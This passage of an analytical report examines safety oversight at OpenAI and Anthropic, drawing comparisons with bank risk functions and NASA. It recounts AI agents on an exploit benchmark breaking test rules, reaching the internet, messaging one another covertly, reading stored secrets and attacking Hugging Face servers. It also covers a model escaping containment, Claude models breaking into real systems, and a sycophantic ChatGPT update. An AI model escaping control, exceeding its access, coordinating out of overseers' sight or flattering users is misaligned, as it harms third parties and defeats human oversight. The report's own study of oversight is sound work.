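| Work lost, in full-time reviewers | 50 | 100 |
| Work lost if people moved every six years anyway | 25 | 50 |
| Fully trained members of a specialist team of six | 4 | 2 |

The loss lasts as long as the policy does, because a new group is always learning. Compared with people moving voluntarily every six years, the rule reduces capacity by the equivalent of 25 to 50 reviewers. Small teams are most at risk. If six people cover biological weapons risks and each needs two years to learn the subject, only two are fully trained at any time, and both will leave within a year. If all six started together, nobody would be fully trained for the first two years.

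The 12-month gap has a different drawback. If 40 people a year move from the teams that build the models to the review staff, then at any time 40 reviewers are barred from the work they know best. If the lab releases a major model every four months, three releases go by before a new reviewer may examine the old team's work, and by then some of what the reviewer knows about it is out of date. A reviewer who spends the first year learning another area and then moves to the old team's work has only two years left before the next rotation.

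The benefits could still outweigh these losses. Suppose the number of flaws reviewers notice falls in proportion to the work lost, and they used to raise half of the flaws they noticed. They would then have to raise 55% to make up for one year of learning, or about 63% for two. The Argentine officers' candor increased by much more than this as a handover approached, but their loan ratings are not directly comparable with reviews of AI models.

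A cheaper option is to keep the specialists where they are and have a second reviewer repeat a random sample of their assessments. This would extend Hertzberg and colleagues' suggestion that random rotation could preserve the incentive at lower cost. Re-checking would work only if the second reviewer could see the original test results and benefited from finding mistakes.

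## OpenAI: safety teams placed under research

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has often changed its safety leaders, though no rotation rule requires it to, and has closed or rearranged most of the teams they led. The latest change, in July 2026, put the safety teams, which judge the company's models, under an executive who is also responsible for research, the division that builds them.

### Who has led safety since 2023

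Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays reporting by The Information, describes the three teams that replaced his division. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing new models' dangers. OpenAI later had two more safety teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

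TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. It dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024, when that team's head resigned, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months.

| Leader | Safety post | Previous post | What came next |
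| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Joint heads of Superalignment, 2023 to May 2024 | Chief scientist (Sutskever) and head of alignment (Leike) | Both left OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems, until 2024 | Research at OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Policy research at OpenAI | Left OpenAI |
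| Joshua Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment, 2024 to February 2026 | Research at OpenAI | Chief futurist, then resigned in July 2026 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, 2024 to July 2026 | AI safety analyst at OpenAI, from 2021 | Left OpenAI |
| Mia Glaese | Vice-president of research and safety, from July 2026, reporting to the chief research officer | Vice-president of research and head of alignment | – |
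| Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems, from July 2026, reporting to Glaese | Led safety teams at OpenAI | OpenAI's "head of safety" by August 2026 |

The reporting line is clear only for the last two. Heidecke is the most obvious example of promotion from within, since he joined as an analyst and was running safety systems three years later. But unlike Dawson at HBOS, he rose through safety work rather than a product or sales team.

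Heidecke's job had a different conflict built into it, regardless of his earlier career. According to TNW, his work covered aligning models, designing rule-based rewards for their training, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. In Schuett's scheme, training a model to behave is first-line work. If the tests showed that a model misbehaved, Heidecke, as head of safety systems, would partly be criticising his own department's safeguards.

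The next-job incentive may also work differently at OpenAI than in a bank. Weng left for a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. A safety researcher who can easily get a job at another AI company has less reason to please OpenAI's managers. But a researcher known for blocking launches might be less welcome at a competitor, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

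### The July 2026 memo

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that safety head Heidecke was leaving. The safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose role Chen had expanded to cover safety as well as research. She was previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, according to Wong's *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*. Jain would run safety systems until the company found a permanent head. By TNW's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

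Chen justified the change by telling staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, quotes another passage in which Chen wrote that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. A team that sees a model only in the last weeks before launch will find its faults when they are hard to fix, and faster releases were leaving fewer of those weeks. Kaplan and Mikes used much the same reasoning to justify placing risk managers beside traders.

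Critics respond that a safety team inside research has less structural independence than one that reports separately, and less leverage to delay or block a product. aidatumpoint counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, but argues that the reporting structure matters more than the number of departures. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, so a request to hold back a model ends up with Chen, whose staff built it.

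Both arguments could be right, because they are about different stages of a reviewer's job. Early access makes it easier to notice a flaw, but having a boss who wants the model finished may make it harder to raise the flaw or get anyone to act on it. Neither argument mentions that Glaese, the executive who was in charge of training models to behave as intended, now also oversees the teams that test whether they do.

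Like NASA's safety offices, OpenAI's safety teams need resources, in their case computing power as well as money. OpenAI estimates that its newest system for monitoring models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A research chief who also controls safety has to decide how much computing power to give to monitoring when it could be used to train the next model.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

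In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to work out whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design ways to contain the risk. According to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), Dylan Scandinaro had led the team only since February.

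OpenAI denies the report. An update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. TNW, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

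Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team.

The practical difference is who combines the separate assessments. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one, but Jain was also running the rest of safety systems, in a role that had begun as an interim appointment. Whoever combines the assessments needs good information from each specialist. The central risk staff at HBOS lacked it, and it is too early to know whether Jain gets it.

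### The update that testers thought was slightly off

The first well-documented test of internal challenge at OpenAI came more than a year before Chen's memo. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's reviews.

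OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more high-scoring answers. This update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the score that had been limiting flattery.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the model through automated tests, safety tests, trials with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with experts, which staff called "vibe checks". The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The only sign of a problem came from the vibe checks, where some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more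 concerned about its tone and style and did not call it sycophantic.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few experts' impressions. It chose to release the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call," and finished the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was obvious, and on Monday the company began withdrawing the update.

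The testers were insiders, which seems to have helped them notice the problem. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written principles for how a model should behave. They sensed something that the measurements missed, but they had difficulty getting others to heed them. Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify his worry about the cold.

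OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, how hard they pressed them or who made the decision, so it is unclear whether this was a real challenge or a remark that nobody followed up. The change it promised would help in either case. OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception or an unreliable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and even when trials with users looked good.

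### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the investigation, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behaviour.

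OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) kept trying ever riskier ways to get the answers. Against the test's rules, they reached the internet and left one another messages through a server that supplied software packages.

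The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Signs of trouble had been appearing since the spring, when OpenAI was training the research model that later led the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
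| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the people who led the response in July |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy use by agents put the package server out of action | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed |
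| 11 and 12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and connected them to the attack |

Staff noticed the problem about six weeks before the attack, so this was mainly a failure to raise it with the right people and act on it. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, says some of those warnings "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

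The decision of 27 June looks most like normalised deviance, because the responders knew about the message board and let the work continue. But it was a single decision, and they may instead have treated the board as a security nuisance without realising what agents might do once they could cooperate. The later response fits that explanation better, because the people in charge on 5 July were apparently unaware of the board, and they wiped it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server.

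Chen's memo can't be blamed for any of this. Staff missed or discounted warnings in May, June and early July, and news of the reorganisation came out on the day an agent found the Hugging Face passwords it would use. The safety teams may already have been close to research, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account who the on-call staff reported to or what jobs they had held before.

The incident gives some support to Chen's argument. The danger arose during internal testing of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety team that only checked models before launch would never have seen it. But the incident also supports the critics, because preventing such an attack means stopping training runs and tests, which disrupts the research division more than anyone else.

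It also shows how much risk safety work itself can create. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to learn which safeguards a model needs. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company needed someone to check the staff who run its safety tests, in addition to the kind of check a bank would expect its second line to make on the lending desk.

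In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that managers were regularly briefing the committee on new controls. These powers are useful after an accident, but they would have been more useful on 27 June, and a committee of directors can act that early only if someone tells it.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company was pausing some work on Astra, its next major model, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused the work because, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This policy, first published in December 2023, links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it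 must have. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

News reports have tended to run several pauses together. The three below come from OpenAI's announcements between 7 August and 1 September.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
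| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The possible Critical rating | From 7 August until each piece of work met the rules |
| The largest planned training run | Both | Until 28 August |

On 18 August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the first of these as something OpenAI "would" do. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the OpenAI announcement that article covered, refers to the two weeks in the past tense.

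So the halt was real, and OpenAI said that meeting the new rules had caused great cost and delay to its research. A policy written in 2023 required the company to slow down, and it complied after the safety teams had moved under Glaese, which is a point in favour of her structure.

The pause is weaker evidence that reviewers can challenge managers. OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, and its leaders had their own reasons to be careful. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company would "act unilaterally" on safety until the industry agreed on common standards. No account describes a safety leader demanding the pause and an unwilling executive giving way. Challenging managers is hardest when they want to continue, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have wanted the pause in August 2026.

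The wording of the rule may have mattered more than anyone's courage. It was enough that the tests could not show Astra was safe, and nobody had to prove it was dangerous. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove danger. OpenAI's new alarm procedure follows the same principle as the Astra rule. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that procedure, the responders of 27 June would have needed a good reason to carry on.

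On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the safeguards were now good enough for release. The evidence came largely from OpenAI's own tests. In one, it laid traps for models working on ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, went for the traps in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI trained Astra to behave, designed the test and judged the outcome.

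OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models reach levels that were hypothetical when the policy was written, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing resembles that of the HBOS credit committee, which routinely raised limits as they were reached. So far OpenAI has instead tightened its safeguards, adding monitoring and stronger security earlier in development, but it is not yet clear whether the new framework will continue this.

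### A second escape and the outside assessors

The August reforms did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed and that OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models.

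OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that no lab should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. That would again put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

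OpenAI has also begun a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced the pilot. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Unlike Jain's staff, these assessors come from other organisations, and Chen does not decide their pay or promotion. If they find more than the internal teams do, it will be hard to tell whether their origin or their reporting line was responsible. They also depend on OpenAI for access, much as an outsourced auditor depends on keeping the contract, so the rules on disputes and publication will matter a great deal.

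### Resignation as dissent

Some of OpenAI's safety staff have objected most openly when they left. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

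Kokotajlo was already worried about OpenAI's changing culture, but said that the events of November 2023 "sealed the deal". The board dismissed Altman that month and soon had to take him back. Three directors who focused on safety then lost their seats. Banks that want independent risk officers usually make them answerable to the board. The episode suggests that this would do less to protect their independence at OpenAI, where the directors who fell out with the chief executive had to leave.

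The most relevant resignation is that of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarises his 3 October essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

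If Robinson is right, moving safety out of research would not be enough, because a separate team would still have to meet the same launch dates. His opinion carries some weight because of the job he held, but it does not show what he told managers before he left or what they did about it.

In Packer's terms, leaving is closer to disengagement than to dissent, but someone who publishes their reasons for leaving is plainly still trying to change the group. The drawback is that the company hears the criticism once and then loses the critic, and the remaining staff may be the ones who were more comfortable all along.

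Most departures are not evidence of dissent. When a safety leader leaves without a public reason, the cause could be protest, a better offer or exhaustion. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures in the summer of 2026, including those of Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year. But senior people were also leaving other parts of OpenAI in the same months.

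### Origin or reporting line?

OpenAI's history provides very little evidence about whether it matters if overseers come from inside the business. Everyone in the table of leaders already worked at the company before taking the safety post, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. Most had also come from research or safety work, which makes them poor examples of people promoted from a business to restrain it. An insider's background clearly mattered only in the case of the sycophantic update, where it helped.

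This case is better suited to examining the reporting line, but a simple comparison of before and after would be misleading. OpenAI launched the sycophantic update and overlooked the warnings about its agents before July 2026, and it paused training more than once afterwards, which seems to favour putting safety under research. But the attack on Hugging Face came to light within days of the reorganisation and would have made almost any management more cautious.

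Critics worry about what will happen when there has been no recent accident and a safety team wants to delay a model that the research division considers ready. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. If the research division gets both powers, its leaders will be in much the same position as Mulloy at NASA, who could impose a constraint and then waive it.

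## Anthropic: a co-founder as the officer for its safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written policy that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Two of the company's co-founders have held the officer post in turn, and both kept senior technical jobs while they did.

### The officer's duties

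The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The first version dates from September 2023. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, interprets unclear passages and deals with reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive also approve each risk report, a published assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, due every three to six months. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints, pays and dismisses the officer. The Basel Committee's guidance for banks covers appointment,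 pay and dismissal.

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity. The current policy does not name the officer, so it is unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post.

Both men kept their old jobs, unlike the reviewers promoted from within at HBOS and Credit Suisse. In a bank's terms, a chief science officer who also approves models belongs to both the first and second lines. If he finds a model too dangerous to release, he holds back work he probably helped direct.

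A co-founder has two advantages over HBOS's risk directors. Colleagues will find him hard to ignore, and he has little need of a promotion. But he presumably owns many shares, and a long delay could reduce their value. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, but has no such rule for the officer.

### Reporting a breach and disagreeing with the policy

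Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can take a report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a member of the board. The board hears about reports every quarter, even unfounded ones. Anthropic promises to protect those who report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and published the updated rules the next month, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026).

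These are better protections than Paul Moore had at HBOS, but they cover breaches of the policy, not disagreement with it. An employee who thought Anthropic was wrong to weaken the policy would have had no breach to report, because the rules allow the company to change it.

Staff can disagree more directly by commenting on draft risk reports. Their comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to hold it to account. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026 everyone with ordinary clearance did, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was very sensitive and the company was growing. A known problem is hard to hide from that many readers, though junior staff may be reluctant to criticise a report that a co-founder is about to approve.

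### What version 3.0 dropped

Under the earlier versions, if a model was about to reach a capability level before the safeguards required for it were ready, Anthropic was to pause until they were. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that this promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, the same capability level without equivalent safeguards.

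Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to the safeguards already in place, but more demanding ones for future models, such as security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals, and to grading its own progress towards those goals.

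The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The chief executive and the officer jointly propose any change to the policy, so if Kaplan was still the officer, these were his official reasons as well as Amodei's.

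### The account of the man who led the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky advised Anthropic on the policy from about 2024, joined full-time in January 2025 and reported to the officer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and led the drafting. So at least some of the pressure to loosen the promise came from the staff who oversaw it, not only from people who wanted to release models faster.

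Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the security that the old targets required in that time without stopping development, possibly for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to be careful. In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected future dangers to stay in this "grey zone" for a long time, during which a company that stopped work would look alarmist.

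His third reason is the most relevant to oversight. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down under its own policy. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to be free of the pressure.

This is rare first-hand testimony that a rule meant to strengthen oversight can make reviewers less willing to raise the most serious findings. It only partly supports the rewrite, because a bank whose risk staff felt unable to report a breach could either reduce the penalty for breaches or give the assessment to people who would not suffer from the result. Anthropic reduced the penalty in February but did not give outside assessors real access until the autumn.

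### How critics read the change

A critic replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had urged outsiders to hold the company to the thresholds. The critic called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of a firm commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

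The critic had also argued for some time that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the rule before it had to comply. By the critic's account, employees dismissed the warning and recommended deferring to the company's security experts. Karnofsky had privately thought the target unachievable if AI advanced quickly, but had assumed that companies would object to targets they couldn't meet. An outsider with only amateur knowledge of computer security was therefore more willing to call the target unachievable than the people best placed to know.

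Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. But they had never thought a pause very likely. They argue that keeping the promise and then using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

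The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among nine complaints about the company in October 2026. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model.

### Could an officer have stopped it?

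Nothing public suggests that the officer opposed version 3.0, and the procedure gave him little reason to. The officer helps to propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. An officer who disagreed with the change could perhaps have refused to propose it, but if the chief executive can replace the officer, refusing would only have delayed it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sits on the board, as does his fellow founder Daniela Amodei (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*). The officer still had some power, because a co-founder's resignation in protest would have embarrassed the company far more than most departures.

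Karnofsky's detailed reasons, and the year he spent on them, suggest an informed judgement. But the people who made it also stood to benefit from it, so the lack of any independent challenge matters. Staff debated whether the roadmap would drive safety work as hard as the old promise had, but none of them had the power to refuse the change.

The policy's history also raises the possibility of a drift like the one at NASA, where each accepted exception became the next standard.

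| Change to the policy | What was happening at the time |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024: time allowed between full tests raised from three months to six | The latest tests had been three days late |
| May 2025: security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The standard took effect the same month |
| February 2026: lower of two thresholds for AI that does AI research removed | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
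| July 2026: remaining threshold for AI research revised | In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold |

The first three changes made compliance easier just as it was becoming difficult, much as the HBOS credit committee raised limits when lending reached them. But Anthropic recorded every change in public and gave its reasons. It argued, for example, that a three-month timetable forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This is not normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense, because people who openly rewrite a limit are still aware of it.

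It may still have a similar effect, because each new version is easiest to compare with the one before. For example, the policy in force before February required Anthropic, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, and made the positive case a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic gave up the obligation but kept much of the paperwork, because it had by then promised to write reports on this risk for its most capable new models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

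The last row of the table supports Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to be honest about dangerous capabilities once admitting to them no longer forced a pause. Nine months after he made the prediction, Anthropic made such an admission.

Anthropic still delayed a release after the promise ended. In November 2026 it held back its latest frontier model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. As with OpenAI's pause in August, the chief executive wanted the delay, so it does not show whether the officer could have imposed one on him. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop altogether if it believed that AI could not be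 built safely. A written threshold was supposed to settle when to stop under the old policy, but the decision now depends mainly on what he and the officer believe.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust gained its main powers over risk reports in April 2026, two months after the rewrite. It can now ask for an outside review of all or part of a report, Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. The chief executive and the officer can approve a report by themselves unless Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. In that case, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

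These powers fill a gap in version 3.0, which required an outside review only if a report both covered a model above the threshold for automated AI research and omitted information that readers needed to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at any time. It is not publicly known whether the Trust has done so. If Anthropic followed its rules, the Trust should at least have approved the reviewers for the August 2026 report.

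The Trust's record on its older duties is mixed. It was supposed to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but the 2025 article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that the company's website still listed only four directors in all.

Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor and former judge, joined the Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to take a job at Anthropic, according to the company. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee. But the Trust decides who may review the company, and its remaining members now know that they could get a job there. A cooling-off period like the one for senior American bank examiners would weaken the incentive to be lenient.

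### What METR's reviews changed

METR, the non-profit research group that also investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, has done most of the outside reviewing. The reviews began with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting against human wishes and contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and one by METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, this time using some unpublished evidence.

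METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic for pay or promotion, but they are not complete outsiders. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, so METR is now reviewing how Anthropic applies a kind of policy that METR helped to invent. Karnofsky also warns that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and could become major donors to non-profits like METR. The policy excludes reviewers who are relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic, but it does not exclude friends or people who hold the same assumptions.

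The reviews of the August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of access matter. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

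On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get closer access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its results. Akinai (2026), a Japanese journalist, reports that the team has six members who can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

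METR used extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can check little of the reasoning. METR (2026) discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions on risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that METR disagreed with Anthropic and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they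 have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, defined as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which says the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. METR's view may have contributed to the decision, but an earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold. The law on misleading investors may also have influenced the decision.

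The decision also exposed an ambiguity in the policy, which requires an outside review when a particular model crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. A company that has met the threshold because of models it expects to build may therefore have no model that triggers the review.

### Who found the break-ins

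The best evidence of how well Anthropic's staff notice problems comes from tests in which Claude broke into real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A separate incident came to light in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, had deliberately given a model internet access.

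| Incident | Who found it | Disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three break-ins during the partner's tests | Anthropic, by searching about 141,000 transcripts | 30 July 2026 |
| Unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test | 4 August 2026 |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 | Anthropic, after finding transcripts that its first search had missed | 9 September 2026 |

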